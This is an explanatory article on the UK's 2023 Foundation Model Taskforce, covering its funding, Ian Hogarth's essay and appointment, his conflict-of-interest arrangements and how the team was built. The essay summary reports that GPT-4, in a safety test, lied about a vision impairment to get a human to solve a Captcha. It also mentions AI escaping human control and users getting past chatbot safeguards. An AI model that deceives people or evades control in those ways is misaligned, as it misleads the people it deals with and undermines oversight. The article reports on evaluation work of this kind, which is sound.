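# The UK Foundation Model Taskforce and Ian Hogarth's appointment as its chair, 2023

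## What the government announced in April 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in the spring of 2023, with £100 million, to build the UK's expertise in the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly called for the race towards very powerful AI to slow down, became its chair. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called the AI Security Institute. The plan that ministers published in April 2023, however, dealt mostly with economic growth and better public services.

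A foundation model is an AI system trained on a very large amount of data that can be used for many different tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which processes and generates text. One runs ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Earlier systems did well mainly at narrowly defined tasks, according to *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing by the AI Council, a group of outside experts who then advised ministers on AI. The new models were broader and easy for anyone to use, but they cost so much to build that a few large companies dominated the field. The Council sent ministers a memo on the subject in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 it warned that unless the government built up "national capability", the country risked a technology gap that would become harder to close.

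In February 2023, Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer of the telecoms company BT, told MPs that the UK was in an "AI arms race" and should make a national investment in large language models, Tech Monitor reported. The idea of a British rival to ChatGPT soon became known as BritGPT.

The department that would house the taskforce was only weeks old. On 7 February, the Prime Minister announced the break-up of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (Dunton, 2023, *Sunak breaks up BEIS and ‘refocuses’ DCMS*). He combined parts of it with parts of the culture department to form the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which lasted until July 2026. Michelle Donelan became its first Secretary of State, with the job of keeping the UK at the forefront of science and technology.

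The taskforce first appeared in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the UK's security, defence and foreign policy. The government cited ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard as signs of what foundation models could do, and promised a joint body with industry to "advance UK sovereign capability" in them. The passage, in a chapter on gaining strategic advantage, does not mention safety. Ministers had not yet settled what the new body would do, since one of its first priorities was to "present a clear mission". Donelan (2023) gave MPs little more detail at the end of the month, saying in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that the taskforce would "define and deliver the right interventions and investment".

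### The press release of 24 April

The government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April, the same day Sunak was courting some 200 chief executives at a London conference, according to The Independent's *Government pledges £100m investment for AI taskforce*. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, set out two aims for what it called initial start-up funding: "sovereign capabilities" and "broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models" across the economy.

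The taskforce was to invest in "foundation model infrastructure" and in "public service procurement", meaning the purchase of AI for public services, to create openings for British innovation. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months, by late October 2023. They named no particular service, supplier or model. The examples given of what the technology might do were faster diagnosis and drug discovery in health, and less drain on teachers' time in education.

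Experts from government and industry would staff the taskforce, which would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers had not yet chosen a chair but promised to announce one "later in the summer". Until then, Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research, would advise them on the taskforce's development. Tech Monitor had reported in March that Clifford would be the chair, but in April the government named him only as an adviser.

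The meaning of "sovereign" was unclear. The law firm Akin's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a summary from the same day, described models "meant to rival AI technologies like ChatGPT", and Engadget's headline, *The UK will spend £100 million to develop its own 'sovereign' AI*, suggested the same. But Sunak told Tech Monitor he would not commit any of the money to a BritGPT. "We're trying to figure out what the right thing for us to do is," he said, and the answer might combine building models with access to talent and research. The taskforce would advise on that choice. Existing policy allowed for all of these options. The government's framework for critical technologies covered owning them, collaborating on them or securing access to them, and the AI Council had applied all three approaches to foundation models.

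Michael Wooldridge of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, leaned towards ownership. He told Tech Monitor that it was "utterly unacceptable" for public bodies to have to feed sensitive data to large technology companies' algorithms. He said the main obstacle was the country's shortage of computing power.

The taskforce's £100 million was separate from the government's budget for computing power. In the Budget of March 2023 the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had committed around £900 million to an "exascale" supercomputer and a new AI Research Resource. An exascale machine performs a billion billion operations a second, and Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* noted that only one was then known to exist, in the United States. The £900 million was still "subject to business case approval", according to *ICT*, a written answer to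 Parliament by the science minister (Freeman, 2023). Scientists could not tell how much of it was for AI. In *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, Coveney wondered whether there was a separate AI project or whether ministers merely meant that an exascale machine would suit AI work. UKRI, the national research funder, later confirmed in *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* that there was a separate project. The April release described the £100 million as "on top of" the £900 million and gave the taskforce a part in steering how the government invested the larger sum.

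### How much of it was about safety

The release uses some form of the word "safe" more than a dozen times, including in the headline, and often pairs it with "reliable" or "trustworthy". However, all of its figures support the economic case for AI. According to the release, AI would add billions of pounds to national output, its broad adoption could triple the rate of productivity growth, and it might raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade.

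The government undertook to work with the sector on the safety and reliability of foundation models "both at a scientific and commercial level", and wanted the UK to be a "global standard bearer" on safety. Donelan went further, saying that "the greatest capability we can develop" lay in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that this "is exactly what this taskforce will prioritise". Her statement is evidence that safety was part of the taskforce's mission from the start.

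Her reason was that safety would give businesses and the public the trust they needed to "confidently adopt this technology". This is roughly how safety works for a car or a medicine, as a quality that persuades people to use the product. The government names no specific harm in its own paragraphs, and the word "risks" appears only once, in a supporting quotation from Marc Warner, the chief executive of the AI company Faculty. Neither of the two spending lines was for safety research, though "infrastructure" might have included it.

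The UK government's AI white paper of 29 March listed "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" (threats to humanity's survival from AI of broadly human ability) among high-impact but low-probability risks, and assigned a planned central risk function to monitor them. The AI Council set out seven functions that national policy on foundation models should deliver. The first was a "proving ground" for "rigorous testing of the functionality and limitations of foundation models". The others included private-sector growth, adoption where society needed it, and national security.

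People who worried about catastrophic risk from AI did not see the announcement as a victory. *The UK government has recently made some big investments in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the main motive seemed to be economic growth, that it was unclear what ministers meant by safety, and that the money was more likely to advance AI capabilities than safety. One commenter was relieved that the sum was too small to make Britain a major player. The government's position had hardly changed a month later. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 24 May, a minister still described a taskforce "responsible for accelerating the UK's capability" (Scully, 2023).

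### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

The government said in April that it had modelled the new body on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, but did not explain what it meant to copy. Its June announcement of Hogarth's appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, emphasised "authority and agility".

The original taskforce, for vaccines, dated from April 2020. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had concluded that Whitehall lacked the skills to find and buy unproven vaccines, and proposed a specialist unit led by outsiders. Kate Bingham, a life-sciences investor, chaired it from May to December. In *From Wartime to Peacetime*, Bingham (2021) recalled insisting on a personal mandate from the Prime Minister. She brought in people from the drug industry, put them alongside civil servants who knew how to negotiate contracts, and took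 proposals to a single committee of Cabinet ministers. According to the taskforce's end-of-year report (UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020), a ring-fenced budget had also made speed possible.

Admirers of the model tend to overlook the limits on Bingham's freedom. She reported directly to the Prime Minister and was not accountable to the business or health departments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), but a separate official was accountable for the taskforce's performance through the normal channels. Bingham stressed that only ministers could commit public money.

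Officials shortlisted 23 of about 190 vaccines in development and began detailed checks on 12. By 8 December 2020 they had signed contracts for five, covering 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The contracts included £914 million in upfront payments, agreed before the regulator had approved any vaccine, and some of that money was not refundable.

Part of this applies quite well to AI. Bingham complained mainly that government had too few scientific and technical people, and the shortage was surely at least as great in AI, where even researchers disagreed about what the models could do. An outside chair with the Prime Minister's backing might recruit specialists whom the ordinary civil service would not attract.

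The AI taskforce's product was less clearly defined than the vaccine the government sought in 2020. Nobody knew then whether a vaccine would work, and in June of that year officials put the chance of developing one and deploying it on schedule at between 26 and 77 per cent. But everyone knew what they were trying to buy, a regulator was ready to judge it, and the doses could be counted. The AI taskforce had to write its own mission, the Prime Minister had not decided whether he wanted a national model, and there was no accepted test for a "safe and reliable" one. The taskforce's role was still open to debate in July 2023, when *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023) proposed that it concentrate on evaluating the most advanced models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

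The April 2023 announcement most clearly lacked measurable aims. Three years later, when another government set up a second AI taskforce on the vaccine model, Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* listed "clear, measurable aims" first among the reasons for the original's success.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, made a related complaint at the time in *What's the rush*. He compared the April and June announcements and asked whether the £100 million was for sovereign capability and public-sector pilots or for safety research, and whether there was "money for both". He also questioned whether ministers were taking the vaccine parallel too far by choosing a chair without any visible open competition. He feared a repeat of the scandal over the pandemic purchase of protective equipment, since emergency buying in 2020 did not always go as well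 as it did with vaccines.

Most early criticism was that £100 million was too little. Harry Keen, who ran the London AI company Hazy, called it a "small ticket" in comments published by BusinessCloud. He reckoned that the United States and China were each investing at least a hundred times as much, and that single American companies were raising similar amounts. EM360Tech (2023) called it "a drop in the ocean" beside the more than £11 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI. Others were more positive. Ritam Gandhi of the digital agency Studio Graphene told BusinessCloud that the taskforce was "an encouraging development for British tech".

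Keen's objection is strong if the taskforce was going to compete in building models. The AI Council cited estimates of only $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, but EM360Tech put the cost of building and improving newer ones at several hundred million dollars. The Vaccine Taskforce also had far more to spend, since the business department expected to invest £6.2 billion through it. But the National Audit Office put its running costs up to 2022-23 at £91 million, for a staff of about 200. So £100 million would not be enough for Britain to build models as large as the leading ones, but it could pay for a sizeable team of experts to examine other people's models.

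## Ian Hogarth's essay and his appointment as chair

Ministers chose Ian Hogarth as chair. He was a 41-year-old investor who had "made his fortune betting on machine-learning companies", according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023). He studied engineering at Cambridge, where he specialised in computer vision and in 2005 built a system that learned to label images of breast-cancer biopsies. He then co-founded Songkick, a service that tells fans when bands are playing nearby. Warner Music bought it in 2017, as Reuters noted in *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023).

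From 2014 Hogarth backed more than 50 AI start-ups in Europe and the United States, and in 2021 he launched a venture capital fund, Plural. Since 2018 he and another investor, Nathan Benaich, had written *State of AI*, a widely read annual report on progress in the field. He told TIME that spending time with the people building AI start-ups had shown him things about "where the world was headed" that the public could not see, and that this made him uncomfortable.

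### The argument of the essay

The Financial Times published Hogarth's essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, in mid-April 2023, less than two weeks before the government announced £100 million for the taskforce. The essay opens at a dinner in London that February, where Hogarth asked an AI researcher how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. He defined AGI as a computer system that could generate new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can. The researcher replied, "It's possible from now onwards." Hogarth acknowledged that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

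Hogarth thought the acronym AGI too mild for what the companies were trying to build, so he called it "God-like AI". He defined this as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it. He wrote that such a machine might escape human control or understanding, and in the worst case bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He said nobody had built one yet, but he based his case on the claim that nobody could predict when someone would.

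His main evidence for rapid progress was the growth in computing power. By his figures, the largest AI models of 2022 took a hundred million times as much computation to train as those of 2012. He also described a safety test OpenAI ran on its model GPT-4 before releasing it. Researchers prompted the model to get a worker on a hiring site to solve a Captcha, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

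Hogarth blamed the danger largely on competition, above all between OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. He thought the companies' leaders sincerely believed that success would be good for humanity, had persuaded themselves that the result would be better if their own organisation was in control, and also wanted a place in history. Each company therefore had a reason to keep going even if all of them would have preferred a slower pace, and many leaders admitted to him in private that they had found no way to slow down together. Growing investment was making a slowdown harder. DeepMind had raised $23 million in 2012, when it was the only start-up pursuing AGI, but by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised a combined $20 billion.

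Few people were working on alignment, the research that tries to give AI systems goals compatible with human values. For the 2021 *State of AI* report, Hogarth and Benaich had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI laboratories, making up about 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. These figures measure staff rather than spending and were two years old when the essay came out, but even with a moderate error, alignment researchers would have been a small minority. Hogarth called most of the progress so far "cosmetic". Companies could stop a chatbot from giving some harmful answers, but determined users kept finding ways round the restrictions.

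He compared this with the first atomic test in 1945. Physicists had asked beforehand whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to show by calculation that it almost certainly would not, but nobody could do a similar calculation for a large language model.

Hogarth included himself among those responsible. He held a small stake in Anthropic, and although 42 per cent of its team had worked on alignment in 2021, he considered the company "locked in the same race". He had also found it hard to interest other investors in alignment. He promised to stop investing in companies that added to the race, but to keep backing those working on safety or on narrowly useful AI. He understood the appeal of what more general AI promised, as his younger sister, a doctor, had died of a brain tumour in 2015 while the family hoped for a new treatment.

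Some of his remedies were modest. Legislators could question laboratory leaders under oath about when they expected to reach AGI and what security problems their tests had found, and independent experts could cross-examine them. Governments could regulate access to the most advanced chips, and he thought they had until the end of 2023 to do it. He had also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

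His most ambitious proposal was "the Island". Researchers trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, and attempts anywhere else would be illegal. Systems could leave for commercial use only once they were "provably safe". His precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which an intergovernmental organisation has run without a profit motive for almost 70 years. Narrower AI would go through something like the approval process for new medicines. He did not expect governments to act soon, and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make them act.

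### Objections

Rainer Kattel, a scholar of innovation policy at University College London, wrote on 13 April that Hogarth's essay made "a very convincing case" for a CERN for AI. His post is preserved on upcarta, a website that collects recommendations.

Many critics of such warnings thought they distracted from harm that AI was already doing. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute had attacked the pause letter on these grounds, arguing that talk of existential danger was hype that helped companies attract money, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Hogarth answered in the essay that present and future harms overlap and that governments should tackle both. This is hard to dispute in principle, but the taskforce still had to set priorities for its £100 million. When TIME interviewed him as chair that summer, he said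 the taskforce would put near-term risks first. His examples were cyberattacks and the design of dangerous pathogens, which are far from superintelligence but also differ from the problems Gebru's institute had raised.

Others doubted that AGI was close, or even possible. Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), published a week after the essay, reported scientists' view that algorithms would not surpass people "any time soon". In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, published in December, Orlowski (2023) mocked Westminster's fear of "god-like" AI as science fiction about a technology that "may never exist", and pointed out that chatbots regularly invented facts. He attacked the whole political class rather than Hogarth by name.

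The essay's argument holds even if much of this is true, because it depends only on a real chance that AGI arrives before anyone knows how to control it. The pace of progress since then also supports Hogarth's view over the sceptics'. By May 2026 AI models could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That ability is still well short of a machine beyond human control.

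The Sunday Times' *Time is running out* (2023) accepted that the public should take AI experts' fears seriously but warned that experts are prone to "doom-mongering" and tend to exaggerate the importance of their own field. This is a fair reason to discount the tone of people like Hogarth, but a weaker reason to doubt his figures. In April 2023 he also had a financial reason not to exaggerate the dangers, since a race among AI companies was likely to make his shares more valuable.

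One reader, an investor with one AI start-up, wrote a long rebuttal in 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Artificial Intelligence - it's about where the Buck stops*. He objected to the phrase "God-like", which he thought would frighten people and drive religious believers out of the debate. His better argument was that whoever connects an AI system to machinery is responsible for what follows, and that talk of God-like powers lets people blame a machine for their own crimes. He was responding to a scenario Hogarth had borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system asked to make the oceans less acidic uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. But Hogarth's essay does hold people responsible, because it criticises company leaders who act without democratic oversight. Legal liability is also little use against a disaster that leaves no survivors to enforce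 it.

The CERN proposal was the part of the essay most open to criticism. In *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*, a Financial Times columnist who founded the start-up news site Sifted called it "a smart idea" but found it hard to imagine how governments could create such an agency rapidly. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, complained that people use the label for different things, including an institute that tests models and a publicly funded competitor to the commercial laboratories.

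Hogarth's own version of the Island depended on the ban. If governments built the Island but let private companies carry on, they would only add another competitor to the race. The ban would have needed at least the agreement of the United States, which a British taskforce could not provide.

### The appointment

The government announced on 18 June 2023 that Hogarth would chair the taskforce, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. TIME reported that he took no pay because he saw the work as a "critical public service". DSIT describes direct ministerial appointments like his as usually short-term and advisory, but the government promised him and the taskforce "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly, and he was still chair of its successor in 2026.

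The announcement changed the priorities ministers had set for the taskforce in April. Its "key focus" in the coming months would be safety research in the run-up to the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain was to host later that year. The taskforce would also inform work on "international guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards. The announcement no longer used the words "sovereign" and "procurement" or mentioned pilots in public services. It included a new promise from the companies of early or priority access to their models, which the taskforce could study.

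In a Twitter thread the same day, Hogarth wrote, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety." He asked AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch if they wanted to help build "state capacity", the government's own ability to understand and test the technology. Anyone could fill in a form to express interest.

The new emphasis also suited the budget. Hogarth told TIME that companies were spending $100 million "just on a single training run", whereas safety research was "much less capital-intensive".

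Ministers still made the economic case for AI, and adoption remained government policy, though it was no longer the taskforce's first job. In the same release Sunak spoke of growth and better public services, and Chloe Smith, then Technology Secretary, said the taskforce would help to "future-proof our economy". Tech Monitor reported that other ministers were pressing for faster adoption. The Chancellor reportedly hoped that AI would raise productivity enough to pay for tax cuts, and the health secretary wanted it to help the NHS do more without extra staff. The BBC's *Can the UK be an AI superpower?*, a short radio interview, introduced Hogarth as the man responsible for making sure the country benefited from safe AI, and he named protecting British jobs as one of the major challenges.

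After the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, a government witness told a House of Lords committee that so much effort had gone into the taskforce and the summit that "a lot of the dialogue coming from us has been about safety". The witness wished ministers could talk about safety and innovation "with equal emphasis".

The BBC, the government and TIME did not say that Sunak appointed Hogarth because of his essay. The BBC reported that the Prime Minister had asked Hogarth to take the job, but did not say why. The government's account of his qualifications mentioned the *State of AI* report, his commercial experience and his connections across the industry, but not the essay. TIME described the essay and then the appointment, without claiming that one led to the other.

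Matt Clifford, the adviser who was helping ministers set up the taskforce, is the nearest thing to a link between the essay and the appointment. On 13 April he recommended the essay on Twitter and called Hogarth "one of the smartest and wisest people I know". But he clearly knew Hogarth already, and might have suggested him if the essay had never appeared.

Sunak's interest in the risks also predates the appointment. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and surprised them by raising the dangers of AI, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He asked about a public statement they had signed that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to the summit, and got them to agree to let the government test their models before release. The taskforce was therefore already turning towards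 safety before Hogarth, who already believed in that focus, became its chair.

### His investments

Hogarth held shares in AI companies, including some whose products the taskforce might examine. Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary and most senior civil servant, agreed terms with him for managing these interests. The department set out the terms in its register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

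Four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic; Conjecture, a London company working on alignment; Lakera, a Swiss company that makes security tools for language models; and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He sold his shares in the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, the British AI company whose chief executive had praised the taskforce in April, although the department did not consider the company in scope.

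He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair. If a share was worth £10 then and £15 when he sold it, he received £10. This mattered because his work as chair could affect the price. A favourable test result or a government decision to work with a company might make it more valuable. The rule also removed any reason to delay selling in a rising market.

Hogarth did not sell everything at once. The government had said in June that the safeguards would apply "from the start of his role". Four months later, however, Munby (2023) told the Lords communications committee in a letter that she and Hogarth had been through his holdings in detail and "are putting in place appropriate mitigations for each one". The fixed price made the delay less serious if they had agreed on it at the start. DSIT dates the overall agreement to 14 June 2023 but does not say when they settled the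 pricing.

By selling, Hogarth missed a very large gain. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion, The New York Times reported. His stake would have grown less than the company's value, because issuing new shares to raise money dilutes existing ones. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the newspaper, calling the choice "expensive" but right.

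Stability AI was the exception. DSIT does not list it among the holdings he sold, and says only that he "has made arrangements" so that he will not personally gain from the shares, without explaining what they are. The arrangements should remove any financial incentive to favour the company, but outsiders cannot check them.

The other terms bar Hogarth from taking part in purchasing decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest, and from passing confidential information from his government work to his outside businesses. He remained a general partner at Plural throughout, but he takes no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to give up any direct economic interest in those companies, except where he is only a passive minority investor in a collective fund.

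These terms deal well with the most obvious danger, that the chair might enrich himself by treating Anthropic leniently, but they are weaker on less direct interests. Hogarth still earned his living from a fund that invests in technology, and he could not forget what he had learned in government when he returned to the fund's other business. He was also a director of Oriole Networks, which develops optical connections for AI data centres and would presumably gain from a continuing boom in AI. The terms could do little about friendships either. Hogarth had written in the essay that he personally knew many of the people at the frontier of AI, and those connections were part of his value to the government.

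DSIT says that Hogarth also declared other investments, which it judged to be outside the scope of the taskforce's work, but it does not name them. Helsing, a European defence company that uses AI, does not appear in the register, although Hogarth had named it in the essay as one of his investments. DSIT first published the register in October 2024, sixteen months after he took the job. Until then, the public had only the government's general assurance that it had dealt with his conflicts of interest.

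## Building the team and becoming the Frontier AI Taskforce, June to October 2023

When Hogarth took over in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants. By his account, only one was a researcher in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD in April to work for Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary. Hogarth described Rajkumar's background in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the body's name from that September, and wrote that the government needed "more Nitarshans".

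Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought this account left people out. When he and Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords on 12 September, Lawrence said that talk of missing expertise made him "a little annoyed", because he worked at the frontier himself and had advised the government for seven years, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). But Lawrence had served on advisory boards, one of them unpaid. Hogarth was counting staff who could run experiments on models full-time, and the department had almost none.

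### Recruiting against company salaries

Hogarth told the peers that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. Researchers also valued the prestige of the leading companies and what they could learn there. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

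Hogarth also tried to offer working conditions like those at OpenAI or DeepMind. The companies had promised access to their models, and Downing Street's data science team worked with the taskforce on computing power. For larger experiments, the taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. Hogarth had publicly called for recruits, and on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area he discovered that AI researchers had also been urging people they knew to join.

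By 12 September Hogarth had ten people with what he called "real frontier expertise", ranging from recent PhDs to professors. Some had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at non-profit and university groups specialising in AI safety. The taskforce had £100 million in funding, and most of what it had spent so far had gone on bringing in researchers.

Ollie Ilott became the taskforce's director, in charge of its civil servants. He had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a forum post, said he seemed to be new to AI. That probably mattered little, because the taskforce was hiring AI experts and Hogarth, its chair, said he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'".

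Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, a Cambridge specialist in alignment, helped plan the research before the AI Safety Summit in November. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* called his role "consultative".

Two more senior recruits followed in October. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence, including safety procedures for future models. According to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Jade Leung*, she took "a big pay cut" to join the government because she thought a body representing the public should make decisions about AI. Rumman Chowdhury ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence and had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. That summer she had helped organise the largest public event at which volunteers tried to make chatbots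 misbehave. Her job was to develop the taskforce's work on AI's effects on society.

Krueger and Chowdhury did not stay long. In February, Hogarth (2024) announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that Krueger was returning to "academia and advocacy" after six months. Krueger had signed up only for the period before the summit. Chowdhury left little more than three months after the taskforce announced her arrival. Hogarth said they had agreed to find other ways of working together, "in part" so that she could concentrate on her other projects, but did not give the rest of the reason. He wrote that the taskforce had announced her as a research director, but that title does not appear in the October report.

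The same update named two new research directors. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took charge of research on AI's effects on society. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he had led an alignment team. One potential recruit had told Hogarth and Rajkumar in July 2023 that they might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", so his arrival is good evidence that the appeal to mission could attract people with excellent alternatives.

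### Advisers from research and security

The taskforce announced the first seven members of its advisory board in September, including two AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for pioneering work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's alignment team for language models before co-founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit.

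Three members came from national security. Anne Keast-Butler was the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, Matt Collins was the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security, and Alex van Someren was the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, was there to represent people who would encounter AI in everyday services. Matt Clifford, by then one of the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit, became vice-chair.

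Three of the board's seven members were security officials, which reflected Hogarth's view of the problem. AI companies had been trying to work out on their own whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. The government had career specialists in those threats, but few of them knew much about frontier models. Hogarth wanted to bring the two groups together. He believed that Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on the same board.

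### The eleven partners

The taskforce also worked with outside organisations, which was quicker than hiring specialists in every subject. It had 11 partners by 30 October. Their tasks, as the taskforce described them, fall roughly into these groups:

| Risk or purpose | Partner | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | ARC Evals, with Redwood Research and RAND | Assess risks just beyond those of current models |
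| Loss of human control | Apollo Research | Study deceptive behaviour in AI systems |
| Misuse | Faculty | Find out how far language models help a novice who wants to do harm |
| Misuse | Gryphon Scientific | Find out whether they could drive rapid progress in the life sciences |
| Cyberattacks and security flaws | Trail of Bits | Study how frontier AI affects cybersecurity |
| Cyberattacks and security flaws | Advai | Look for vulnerabilities in frontier systems |
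| Harm to society | Collective Intelligence Project | Develop tests of social effects, with its two founders on secondment |
| Support for research | Center for AI Safety | Connect the taskforce with other scientists |
| Support for research | OpenMined | Build tools for safety research across organisations |

According to Dean (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*, Faculty was to identify for the taskforce how much language models "uplift a novice bad actor's capability". Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with the model and without it. A chatbot that repeats textbook facts provides very little uplift, even if the facts sound alarming, while one that corrects a beginner's mistakes at each stage of an experiment might provide a great deal. Faculty was also to consider how future systems could increase the risk.

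Hogarth sold his shares in Faculty, although DSIT judged the company to be outside the taskforce's scope. That judgement is odd, because the taskforce hired Faculty.

### A new name

On 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce because, Hogarth said, the most advanced systems might greatly increase some risks. A model that approached human ability at writing software could worsen cyberattacks, and one that was better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats. He wanted a neutral body to test these systems because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A ministerial statement on 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), similarly said that the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security".

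The change narrowed the subject considerably. A foundation model can be old, small and cheap and still meet the needs of a hospital or a shop. Frontier AI covers only the most capable models, which a handful of companies were building. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who appeared beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing, welcomed the taskforce but said that most uses of AI in the economy "will not require a DeepMind-style model". He wanted the government to invest in smaller, open models as well. His company built open models and stood to gain from that investment, but he was probably right about what most businesses needed.

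Ministers had not formally dropped the April aims. In the September statement they still expected the taskforce to "deliver public sector use cases" and described the £100 million as money to help the UK adopt safe AI. Hogarth told the peers that it was "a sequencing challenge", with national security risks first and opportunities later. Asked whether there would ever be a sovereign British language model, he said that adapting an older open model might achieve something similar for much less than training a new one at the frontier, and he saw no reason to hurry. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, later conceded to the same committee that the emphasis had shifted since the March white paper, whose tone had perhaps stressed innovation "at the expense of safety".

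### A start-up under Treasury rules

Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government" and compared his progress reports to the updates a young company sends its investors. But financially, it was an ordinary part of DSIT. Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, was its accounting officer, which made her answerable to Parliament for its spending. The taskforce's costs went into DSIT's annual accounts, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. Recruits had to follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest and, when they left, the standard rules about taking outside jobs.

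The Vaccine Taskforce had worked in much the same way. The AI taskforce resembled a start-up in its speed of hiring and in Hogarth's direct line to Sunak. The ordinary rules protected public money, but they did not let outsiders quickly see how it was being spent. Neither of the progress reports that autumn included a spending figure.

Lawrence also told the peers that a separate central group could absorb deep expertise faster, but "really struggles to distribute that expertise within the wider organisation". Amazon, where he had worked on machine learning, instead placed its experts close to the teams with problems to solve. This drawback matters less for a team that tests models than for one that has to help schools and hospitals use them. Concentrating on safety therefore suited the way Hogarth was building the taskforce, whereas the April plans would have needed people spread across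 the public sector.

### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 in June, when Rajkumar was its only member, and just over 50 after 11 weeks. It reached 150 by 30 October and 168 by January 2024. Hogarth suggested the measure tentatively in September, but by February he was calling it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

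Counting the team's combined years of experience had some merit in 2023, because the taskforce's main problem was persuading experienced people to join. A headcount would have risen just as much if Hogarth had hired new graduates. The increase from 3 years to 50 is also too large to be explained by how experience was defined, so the department had gained an ability it lacked before.

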